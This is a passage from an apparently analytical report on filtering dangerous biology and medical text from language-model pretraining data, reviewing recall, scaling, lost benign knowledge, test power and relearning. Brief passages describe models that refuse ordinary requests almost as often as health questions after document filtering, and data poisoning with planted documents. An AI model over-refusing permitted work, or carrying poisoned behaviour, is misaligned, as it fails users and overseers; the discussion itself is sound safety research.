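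Three levels of filtering (no filter, an extra weak one and one that removes nearly all flagged text) are too few to draw a curve. A better experiment would start from the strictest filter and put back a random 1, 5 or 20 percent of the documents it removed. The researchers would then know how much flagged text they had added, and the added documents would be typical of the flagged text.

### A curve with known doses

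In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate simple English children's stories into Spanish, so they knew exactly which documents the filter should remove. They then trained models with 64 million parameters on all the English stories and varied the share of Spanish stories that got past the filter. The loss on Spanish was high when the filter removed every Spanish story, but it fell quickly when even a few remained.

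When the collection is large, a filter that misses only a small share of its target text can still leave a lot of it. In this experiment, 20 percent of the Spanish text came to 144 million tokens, so a filter with 99 percent recall would have left about 7 million tokens.

Shilov and colleagues also used their curve to evaluate an alternative to filtering that they had developed. In their method, labelled Spanish text could change only a small reserved part of the network, which they deleted after training. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the finished model had the same loss on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text had also mostly changed the reserved part, so deleting that part removed most of what the model had learned from it. Under ordinary filtering, the model learns as much from each missed document as it normally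 would. Their method made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

The steep curve may not apply to scientific facts. Spanish stories all use the same common words and grammar, so a model trained on the one percent that a filter misses still gains a basic grasp of the language. A paper on one virus contains little information about others, so a filter that misses one percent of virology papers might leave the model with only a few isolated facts.

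### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter by adding errors on purpose. They took the labels from their best token classifier, which agreed with their reference labels 89 percent of the time, and flipped each one with probability r. If a is the original accuracy, the new error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained at each noise level, and the compute slowdown was measured on medical text. The first added errors did the most harm, and further errors made little difference once the labels were poor. This agrees with the steep start of the Spanish curve.

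Randomly flipping labels makes the filter remove harmless tokens as well as miss medical ones, so the test does not isolate the effect of missed text. Random flips also let through a little text on every medical topic, while a real classifier tends to repeat the same mistakes and might, for example, catch all the cardiology text but miss most of the text on home remedies.

A mediocre classifier can still make a good filter if researchers lower its threshold, trading precision for recall. Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of target text and 5 percent of everything else at one threshold, and 99.5 percent and 40 percent at a lower one. Lowering the threshold reduces the share of target text that remains from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, while the share of other text that remains falls from 95 percent to 60 percent. If there was plenty of other text to begin with, the model may be able to learn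 what it needs from what remains.

Rathi and Radford trained models at a range of filtering thresholds and found support for this argument. With enough training compute, stricter filtering brought the models closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss on everything else. It also made them worse at everything, so a developer with little text or compute to spare might prefer a looser filter.

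At one high threshold, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier found only 51 percent of the medical documents, though 94 percent of the documents it flagged were medical. A filter with that threshold would leave almost half of the medical documents in the training text. They used this threshold to pick clear examples of medical text for another purpose. For filtering, they removed the highest-scoring documents until they had taken out 20 percent of all tokens.

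Better classifiers would reduce the need to remove so much text, but they need good labels, which may be scarce for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weak one. For individual tokens, the stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one, but for whole documents it was consistently worse.

### How many documents does a model need?

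If a collection contains one million target documents, a filter with 98 percent recall would miss 20,000 of them. At 99 percent it would miss 10,000, and at 99.9 percent 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98 percent recall for their blocklist on labelled test documents. They used 24,453 papers when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, which is not many more than the 20,000 documents missed at that recall. But the models were trained on those whole scientific papers one after another, and 20,000 assorted web pages scattered among hundreds of millions would presumably teach a model less.

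The number of documents that remain for each fact matters more than the total. For thousands of trivia questions, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

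That is a gain of roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents. If accuracy fell along the same curve as documents were removed, a filter with 98 percent recall would cut a fact's documents from 10,000 to 200 but lower the model's accuracy only from 55 percent to about 38. For a fact with only 10 documents, the same filter would have an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of removing all 10, assuming it misses documents at random.

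By this reasoning, filters should work better on obscure facts than on common ones. That is encouraging for removing technical details about weapons, which presumably appear in few documents, but discouraging for removing knowledge of people, which appears almost everywhere. However, real filters don't miss documents at random. If people discuss a fact mainly in forum slang that the filter doesn't recognise, nearly all the documents about it could get past it.

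In the trivia study, the researchers checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant. Only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something useful. A question with ten documents counted as relevant may therefore have only three or four that state the answer. People given the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, so it is less likely that questions about rare facts are simply harder.

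The study's retraining test is better evidence of causation than its correlations, but it compared only a model trained on all the relevant documents with one trained on none of them. The researchers did not replace the deleted text, so the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps. The test supports the claim that the documents matter, but the evidence for the shape of the curve is correlational.

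Experiments with invented facts can directly test how accuracy changes with the number of times a fact appears, because the researchers set that number. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number, as in the trivia study. The paper suggests that models may need fewer documents than the trivia study implies, because that study also counted documents that mention the right names without stating the fact. It also cites earlier synthetic experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models memorised facts almost perfectly after about 1,000 exposures.

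The logarithmic pattern also appears in ordinary training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in training, and found a strong linear relationship between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalled it. The relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger over time.

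There doesn't seem to be a minimum number of documents below which a model learns nothing. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. It leniently counted a fact as learned after one correct answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear moment when a model learns a fact, so it measures how accuracy changes with the number of encounters. No particular number of remaining documents is therefore safe for a filter to leave. Each further cut lowers the chance that the model knows a given fact.

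### Knowledge that survives without target documents

Even if a filter removed every document about the target subject, a model could still learn something about it from fragments in other documents, as GPT-2 learned a little French from scraps of the language. Medical fragments are far more common than those scraps of French. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that about 59 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token and still passed their document filter.

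Shilov and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Wikipedia. They sorted its English articles into single topics and trained models with 254 million parameters on them. One filter removed only the biology articles. A stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and the resulting model had a higher loss on biology. The other model had evidently learned some biology from the articles on neighbouring subjects. An article on a disease, for example, is correctly labelled as medicine but has to explain some biology. The drawback of the stricter filter was a higher loss on those neighbouring subjects.

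A model may also work out facts that no document states, even in part. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by further training language models on documents that only hinted at a piece of hidden information. This is like working out which city someone means from its distances to other cities, when each document gives only one distance. Across five such tasks, models could state the hidden information without first writing out any reasoning. They could sometimes do this even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not work, which suggests that training combined the hints in a way that reading them together did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

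A filter that checks documents one at a time would have trouble preventing this, because each hint is harmless alone. But the researchers took models that were already trained and trained them further on specially made text with a high concentration of hints. In ordinary pretraining data, hints about a particular laboratory method might be few, inconsistent and billions of tokens apart. The paper calls for more realistic tasks that bear more directly on safety.

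The source of a hint may also matter. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later study of such inferences, describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training text had shown to be reliable. If this also happens in pretraining, a few accurate textbook passages could teach a model more than many forum posts. Two filters that leave the same number of residual documents could then produce models that know different amounts.

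Researchers could measure how well models infer facts from hints by inventing a set of facts and adding only indirect evidence for them to the pretraining text of one model in a matched pair. No document would state the facts, so if that model answered questions about them better than the other model did, the improvement would have to come from the hints.

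## How model size and training compute change the result

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts that the training text only hinted at, so a filter might limit what a small model knows more than what a large one knows. Nearly all published matched pairs are small, because every comparison takes at least two training runs. Their results can guide the developer of a large model only if the gap between the filtered and the unfiltered model doesn't shrink or reverse with size.

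Exam scores are a poor way to track the effect of filtering across scales, because the gap in scores can change even when the filter's effect doesn't. Suppose filtering always has the same effect on the target subject as training with one-thirtieth of the compute. Two very small models would both score at chance. At a medium size, the unfiltered model would do well while the filtered one still scored at chance. With enough compute, both would answer nearly everything correctly, and the gap would disappear again.

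### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown avoids this problem because it measures how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. They estimate it from a line through the unfiltered models' losses at different amounts of compute, which is nearly straight when both axes are logarithmic. The slowdown for medicine grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

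The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute rose with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the researchers probably had to extrapolate to get the 7,000-fold figure, which would make it much less certain than the 30-fold one.

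Slowdowns are so large because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Suppose the unfiltered models' loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, so that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent. If a filtered model's loss is r times that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, then

slowdown = r^(1/0.05) = r²⁰

Assuming an exponent of 0.05, a loss 1.5 times the baseline's gives a slowdown of about 3,300, while slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 correspond to losses 19 and 56 percent higher than the baseline's. The slowdown is very sensitive to the slope of the line. With an exponent of 0.06, the same loss of 1.5 times the baseline's gives a slowdown of only about 860.

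The slowdown grows with scale if loss falls more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine. In a hypothetical example, unfiltered loss falls as C^(−0.05) and filtered loss as C^(−0.04), where C is training compute.

| | Small pair | Pair with 900 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered loss | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Filtered loss | 5.00 | 3.81 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0.96 |
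| Compute slowdown | 87 | 338 |

The slowdown nearly quadruples even though the difference in loss shrinks a little. The large filtered model also predicts the target text better than the small unfiltered one (a loss of 3.81 against 4.00). So a growing slowdown means that larger filtered models fall further behind what they would have known without the filter, not that they know less than smaller ones. Someone worried about misuse also needs to know how much the filtered model can do in absolute terms.

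### Loss, exams and written answers

Rathi and Radford gave medical exams only to their largest models, so there is no evidence on whether the gap in exam scores also grows with model size. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which was a retained subject, but neither filtering method noticeably affected scores in the rest of science or the other retained subjects.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions. In the text, the answers are 10 times less correct than the baseline's and 4 times less relevant and coherent. In the graph's caption, the figures are up to 20 times and 3 times.

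Measuring loss may exaggerate the effect of loss masking, because a model that is never trained to predict medical words may assign them low probabilities even if it has learned something about them from context. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this bias, and they used exams and written answers partly because of it.

Slowdown is useful for comparing versions of the same experiment. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when researchers started it 40 percent of the way through training than when they filtered from the start. Developers who filter only the last part of their training text may therefore lose much of the benefit.

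Researchers can do the same calculation for retained knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found that their alternative to filtering, which confines target knowledge to a removable part of the network, slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 percent. In their Wikipedia experiment, both models trained on filtered text ended with a lower loss on general topics than the unfiltered model, because they trained for the same number of steps and spent more of them on those topics.

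### Do larger models learn more from what the filter missed?

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. A large model might learn a fact from fewer documents than a small one. It also trains on more text, so a filter with the same recall leaves more target documents in the training data.

Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and their training text grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a developer who trains on ten times as much text needs a filter that misses a tenth of the share of target documents it missed before, so that the same number gets through. But attackers design their documents to have an effect,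 and a stray paragraph about virology would presumably do less.

Rathi and Radford's results show no sign of the problem at the sizes they tried. Their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so about 30 times as much medical text presumably got past the filter, yet the slowdown still grew. They warn that the trend could reverse if sufficiently capable models can learn dangerous skills from a few samples. Their argument for strict filters gives some reason to expect this, because it relies on large models being able to learn the retained subjects from whatever text is left. A model that can do that can probably also learn more from the medical text that the filter misses.

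Some evidence suggests that models can catch up on neglected subjects as they grow. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three text collections and compared how fast they improved in different subjects as compute rose from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Two of the collections came from the web and contained little good material on law or philosophy. In models trained on either of these, performance on MMLU's humanities questions began 21 percent behind science and technology. The gap shrank to 12 percent with one collection and to 4 percent with the other.

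Other gaps widened as compute increased, with the models falling further behind on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English relative to US English. Across ten varieties, the models improved faster on those with more English speakers online. Increasing only model size produced similar shifts, but increasing only the amount of text left the gaps almost unchanged. Model size and the amount of text can evidently have different effects, but Rathi and Radford increased both together.

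These gaps compare one model across different kinds of text, whereas a matched pair compares two models on the same text. Both trends could therefore hold at once. A filtered model might narrow the gap between medicine and its other subjects while falling further behind the unfiltered model on medicine, because the unfiltered model has far more medical text to learn from.

To find out what larger models gain from target documents that a filter misses, researchers would have to vary model size and the number of those documents separately. They would need a target that they could remove completely, such as a set of invented facts. At each model size, they could add back 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents about it and keep the rest of the text the same. If the same 1,000 documents improved large models more than small ones, larger models would be learning more from each missed document. If models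 trained on no target documents also improved with size, they would be inferring answers from the retained text, and a filter that caught more target documents would not prevent it. A second set of runs with more retained text would show whether models learn less from target documents when those documents make up a smaller share of the text.

Shilov and colleagues compared models from 8 million to 64 million parameters in their experiments with Spanish stories. With their alternative to filtering, missed text contributed less to the finished model as model size increased, but the larger models were also trained on more text. Their measure compares missed text with the same text in ordinary training, so it can't show whether the effect of documents missed by an ordinary filter grows with model size.

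### A filtering result that reverses with scale

Most filters that developers use are quality filters, which remove spam, repetitive pages and other poor text to improve a model overall. They can go from helping a model to harming it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five of them with no filtering, using text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens and on the portion each filter kept, which ranged from 2 to 50 percent, repeating the text for as long as further passes helped. They then measured the average loss on three other collections of text.

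Four of the five filters improved the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, and there was no sign that longer training would change this. Given enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than with any of the five filters, so the smallest model's results did not predict those of the larger models.

The researchers added web documents with their words in random order to the original sample, and the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. They suggest that the model can still learn to associate a country with its capital from a scrambled sentence that names both. They also propose that a large enough network can process bad text separately from good text, and they prove that this happens in a much simpler linear model.

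Unfiltered text needs more compute to outperform filtered text when the collection is larger. Mohri and colleagues project that all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb, one of the five filters, at about 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The projection extrapolates far beyond their largest sample, which had 10 billion tokens, or 1/24,000 of the collection. They expect quality filtering to remain important as long as compute is the bottleneck.

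This doesn't count against topic filters, because they are meant to make the model worse at the target topic, whereas a quality filter works if the filtered model is better than the unfiltered one. If large models learn from almost all the text they are trained on, removing the target text should also reduce their ability on that topic more than it does for small models.

The finding suggests that false positives do more harm as compute grows. A developer with more text than the model can train on can easily replace a wrongly removed document. Once the model trains on all the available text several times over, removing a harmless document deprives it of text it could have learned from. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, with a precision of 44 percent, might then do more damage than it did at 6.9 billion parameters.

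Dropping quality filters would also make topic filtering harder, because the topic filter would have to recognise its target in spam, garbled pages and many more languages. The experiment with scrambled words suggests that a large model could learn associations from pages that a classifier trained on ordinary prose might miss.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers routinely choose training text by testing the options on small models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, checked how often this works. They trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of training text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds each, though they cut most of the repeat runs short. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the one that scored better at a small size also scored better at 1 billion parameters. Using models with 150 million parameters,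 they could predict the better version about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute, although the trends for different versions often crossed.

At those sizes, the larger model used about 44 times as much compute as the smaller one, and one prediction in five was still wrong. The study also checked only whether predictions got the direction of a difference right, not its size. Predictions were better on tests where the gap between the versions' scores was large compared with the noise between runs. A pair of small models should therefore show reasonably well whether a filter lowers scores on its target, where the effects are large, but it would be unreliable for detecting a one-point loss on other tests.

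Results on MMLU and an easy science exam were predictable from very small models, but results on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict from models of any size. Small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models may therefore be a poor way to study the removal of knowledge about people.

Small models can predict more if researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. This let Magnusson and colleagues predict the better version more than 80 percent of the time on several tests, including MMLU and two programming tests, using 0.01 percent of the larger model's compute. Question format also matters. When Held and colleagues scored only the letter of each MMLU answer, scale explained 28 percent of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer, scale explained 61 percent,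 and accuracy was almost as high.

*Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that results from small experiments often don't hold for full-sized models, and proposes a new formula for predicting loss, based on about 1,000 training runs. A better formula would help extend the two lines used to calculate a compute slowdown, but the trend could still change beyond the largest filtered model.

### The distance to frontier models

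The table compares three of the experiments with Mohri and colleagues' figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest current training runs. The compute figures in the last two rows are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Experiment | Largest model | Training compute | Times less than 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 × 10²² | 16,000 |
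| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia biology | 254 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 90 million |

Rathi and Radford's trend covers a 900-fold range of compute, and applying it to the largest models means extending it by a further factor of more than 900,000. Casper and colleagues cite only one result for a much larger model, a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective.

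Biology, the filtering target in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, made up 3.7 percent of the tokens in their Wikipedia text, and they note that truly dangerous material is probably rarer. An unfiltered model may have to be large to learn anything from such rare text, in which case smaller matched pairs would show no gap. Labelling is also easier in small experiments. Rathi and Radford labelled their text using models far more capable than the ones they trained, which the developer of a frontier model can't do.

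The larger the slowdown, the longer a filter would remain useful as compute grew. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. If the slowdown were still 30-fold, a filtered model of that size would match an unfiltered one trained with about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, and so would predict the target text better than today's largest unfiltered models. If the slowdown were 7,000-fold, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the compute used to train today's largest models.

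## What benign and defensive knowledge is lost

A filter strong enough to keep very large models from acquiring dangerous knowledge would also keep them from acquiring any useful knowledge it removed. Some loss is likely because the same documents often contain both. For example, a paper on how a virus escapes the immune system could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built for their biothreat filter includes terms also used in benign and defensive work. A random sample of 100 terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics", "virological surveillance", "memory B cells" and elvitegravir, a drug against HIV. The strong filter removes any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, so it would remove an article on how inactivated vaccines produce memory B cells.

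The blocklist's precision rose from 44 percent to 58 percent on a test set of only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. That set had 12,884 harmless documents, most of them based on general biology papers. The blocklist flagged about 6,900 of these, or 53 percent, as calculated from the published precision and recall. The strong filter may therefore remove around half of the general biology papers in the training text.

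Even a perfectly precise filter would remove some defensive knowledge, because that knowledge is part of the target. The target was defined by the WMDP-Bio exam, and filtering counts as successful when a model loses the knowledge the exam tests. One question is about how an earlier flu infection protects mice against a deadlier strain, which a vaccine developer would want to know. Another is about why it is hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack.

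O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve of the removed documents. Besides news and sport, they include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, a report on the rejection of transplanted lungs, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. Twelve documents are too few to estimate a rate, but several of these would be more useful to a doctor than to someone making a weapon.

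### What the experiments measured

Researchers need to test whether filtering also weakens unrelated abilities such as law or common sense, knowledge of neighbouring science such as cell biology, and defensive uses such as diagnosis, vaccine work and biosecurity. Measured losses in unrelated abilities are small, and noise between training runs could account for much of the 1.7-point drop on MMLU under O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter.

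For neighbouring science, they treat MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as knowledge worth keeping, but their tables give scores only for the whole exam. Those two subjects make up 454 of its 14,042 questions, so a ten-point drop in a model's biology score would lower its overall score by only 0.3 points if nothing else changed.

The 1.7-point drop on MMLU equals about 240 questions. The four biology subjects, which include virology and medical genetics, have 720 questions in total, so accuracy on them would have to fall by 33 points to explain the whole drop, which would put the model far below chance. If the drop is real, some of it must come from other subjects, and medicine is an obvious candidate. The researchers' version of MMLU without biology still includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, so a loss in medicine would count there as a loss of unrelated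 ability.

Chen and colleagues tested knowledge of neighbouring science with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They found that overly aggressive filtering of weapons text did most of its harm to these scores, but they saw no significant drop at their chosen threshold of 0.939. However, they chose among three filters by comparing scores on these questions and the weapons questions, and then reported results on the same tests. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. They could have avoided this by choosing the filter on half the questions and reporting results on the other half.

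The two medical experiments measured biology as a neighbouring subject. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering gave a lower biology loss for the same effect on medicine, but they measured that loss on papers with the medical tokens removed. Glarou and Jaggi similarly measured general loss only on web documents that pass their filter. Both procedures keep medical text out of the test for retained knowledge, but they also exclude harmless text that the filter would mistake for medicine, where the loss of harmless knowledge should be greatest.

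Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a separate test of diagnosis, vaccine development or biosecurity. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 new questions, but told it to ask about creating biological threats and not about biodefence, so their results can't show whether a filtered model is still useful to someone investigating an outbreak.

The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who deliberately filtered out medical text. Their filtered models scored near chance on clinical questions from the American medical licensing exam. This shows only that a broad medical filter removes diagnostic knowledge. A biothreat filter removes less medical text, and its effect on diagnosis is unknown.

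Rathi and Radford also found a drawback that exams would not detect. They trained their models to refuse health questions but answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, while the model trained with token removal learned the distinction well. However, filtering left models worse at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer might therefore find it hard to teach a filtered model to refuse questions about weapons but help with vaccines.

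Models trained on biological sequences instead of language have the same gap in evidence. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. These viruses cause crop diseases as well as human ones. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with those genomes, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

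### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about these losses. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that some developers, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, had reported filtering for safety, but none had described the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect on the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues disclosed more about Anthropic's experiments, including the types of classifier and the change in scores, but described the model only as medium-sized and did not say how much text the filter removed.

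A more recent example is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and says that future filtering will target individual harms. It gives no figures for how much text these filters removed or how much ability the model lost as a result. Beam scored 52 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert reference score of 21.1 percent, so a future filter for biological harms would have a good deal of knowledge to remove, some of it useful.

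### Whether a filter can be precise enough

Researchers disagree about whether filtering can be precise enough for a frontier model. Sceptics argue that a narrow filter removes only text that is plainly about weapons and leaves most of the underlying science. They say a broad filter would reduce dangerous ability further, but the model would also lose chemistry and biology that many more people use for good purposes. Chen and colleagues' result fits the first part of this argument, since their filter did little measurable harm elsewhere but left two thirds of the model's above-chance score on weapons questions. Filtering seems to work best on broad domains of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but those domains also contain a lot of useful science.

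Better models could make this problem worse. One commenter replying to O'Brien online argued that a model with good general knowledge could infer what the filter had removed. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove physics and chemistry altogether or weaken the model's reasoning, which it also needs for harmless work. A model with a search tool might look up the information. A company that has to monitor its model's conversations for that reason may prefer to rely on the monitoring, which it can update without training a new model.

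The case for filtering is that the sceptics' trade-off is an empirical claim, and results from one filter do not settle it. Judging a disappointing result requires knowing how much neighbouring knowledge the model lost for each drop in dangerous ability, how good the filter was, and whether the developer replaced the removed text with harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter brought a 6.9-billion-parameter model close to chance on the cloze test while barely changing its MMLU score. A model may also need less specialised knowledge than the sceptics assume, if most users never ask about advanced virology and the few who do could get access in another way.

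O'Brien wants to know whether a filter can remove knowledge of hacking without harming ordinary software engineering. He calls this plausibly difficult, but says he had expected the same of biology. Cybersecurity may be harder than biology, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

Whether filtering is worth the lost knowledge probably depends on who controls the model. Companies that run models on their own servers can monitor their use, so filtering has to add enough safety to justify the lost science. Sceptics of filtering have a strong case for these companies, at least until someone measures that loss in a large model. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor the people who download them, so they have more reason to accept some loss. The argument that a capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge applies in both cases.

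### Ways to limit the loss

Token filtering might remove only the passage about viruses from a review of Crohn's disease, but it can't separate the harmful and defensive uses of the same fact. If a sentence explains how a virus evades antibodies, removing it also takes that information away from vaccine researchers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. This would work well for a scientist who knows which papers matter, but a doctor facing an unfamiliar infection may not know what to look for, and a model that lacks the background might not suggest the right search.

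A developer could also train two models from one filtered base. Most users would get the general version, and registered scientists would get a specialist version trained further on the removed text. This avoids paying for two full pretraining runs, but the specialist model might not catch up completely. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not catch up completely when trained on the missing biology. That resistance is useful against attackers but would be a defect in a specialist model. A developer would have far more of the removed text to train on, which should help. The developer would also have to check who the users are and protect the specialist model's parameters from theft.

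### How large a loss a test can detect

A test needs enough questions to reveal the loss that researchers care about. Suppose both models answer the same n questions, and d is the share that exactly one of them gets right. The smallest true loss that the test would detect about 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

detectable loss = 2.8 × √(d / n)

The table gives this in percentage points for two values of d. Two models that each score about 50 percent and make unrelated mistakes should have a d of 0.5. Similar models would usually disagree less. The question counts for the first two tests come from Reflection, and the count for WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of WMDP, is from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

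| Test | Questions | Detectable loss, d = 0.25 | Detectable loss, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology (research problems) | 96 | 14 | 20 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (laboratory work) | 200 | 10 | 14 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 7 | 10 |
| MMLU high-school and college biology | 454 | 7 | 9 |
| American medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 4 | 6 |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

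These figures account only for variation in which questions are on the test. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Detecting a two-point loss with d at 0.25 would take about 4,900 questions, more than ten times the number in MMLU's high-school and college biology sets combined.

A filtered model can therefore show "no significant drop" and still have a real loss. Suppose it scores one point lower on those 454 biology questions. With d at 0.25, the 95 percent interval runs from a 3.6-point gain to a 5.6-point loss. The drop is not significant, but if the baseline scored 45 percent, the filtered model could have lost more than a quarter of the baseline's margin over chance.

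Whether a difference is significant also depends on which sources of uncertainty the researchers counted. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for their weapons scores, but the choice of WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions would alone give each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Their figure presumably measures something narrower, such as variation when they repeated the test.

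To claim that a filter does no harm, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, such as two points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. They could measure unrelated abilities with MMLU minus its biology and medical subjects, and neighbouring science with MMLU's biology and chemistry questions plus the laboratory test in the table. The laboratory test would suit only fairly strong models, because a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones, and even Beam scored only 48.5 percent.

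Medical licensing questions would test part of a model's knowledge of diagnosis. For vaccines and biosecurity, experts could write questions about practical decisions, such as which samples to take in an unexplained outbreak or why a vaccine has stopped working. Asking models these questions with and without relevant documents in the prompt would show how much of any lost knowledge a database for trusted users could restore.

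The most direct test of whether filtering removes harmless knowledge would compare how well the filtered and unfiltered models predict documents that the filter flags but biologists judge harmless. Neither model should have seen these documents in training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone could run this test on papers published since the release, without training a new model.

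## Whether the removed knowledge returns through later training

A model may fail a test on the removed subject because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't show it, and more careful testing won't always reveal which. Researchers therefore train the model further on that subject and measure how quickly it improves. A model that never learned virology should need about as much text as any other model new to the subject, while one that has the knowledge but doesn't show it should need very little.

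The idea of measuring how quickly removed knowledge returns comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of passes through the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. A short relearn time suggests that some of the information was still in the model. To judge whether a relearn time is short, researchers can divide it by the relearn time of a model retrained without the data. A ratio near 1 means that the unlearned model needs about as many passes as the retrained one.

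In a matched pair, the filtered model is the one learning the removed material for the first time. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, illustrates why comparison with such a model is needed. After a little further training, its unlearned models produced the removed kind of image less often than the retrained model did on one dataset and more often on another, though each result came from a single run.

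"Recovery" is a slightly misleading word for a filtered model, since later training may be teaching it the subject for the first time. A test for hidden knowledge should use extra training that does not supply the answers, such as training on unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to regain forgotten content from such training, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally should not. Researchers can also train on some of the removed facts and test the model on others that it could not infer from them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used this kind of test and restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method it tried on knowledge from pretraining, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

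### Two results that seem to conflict

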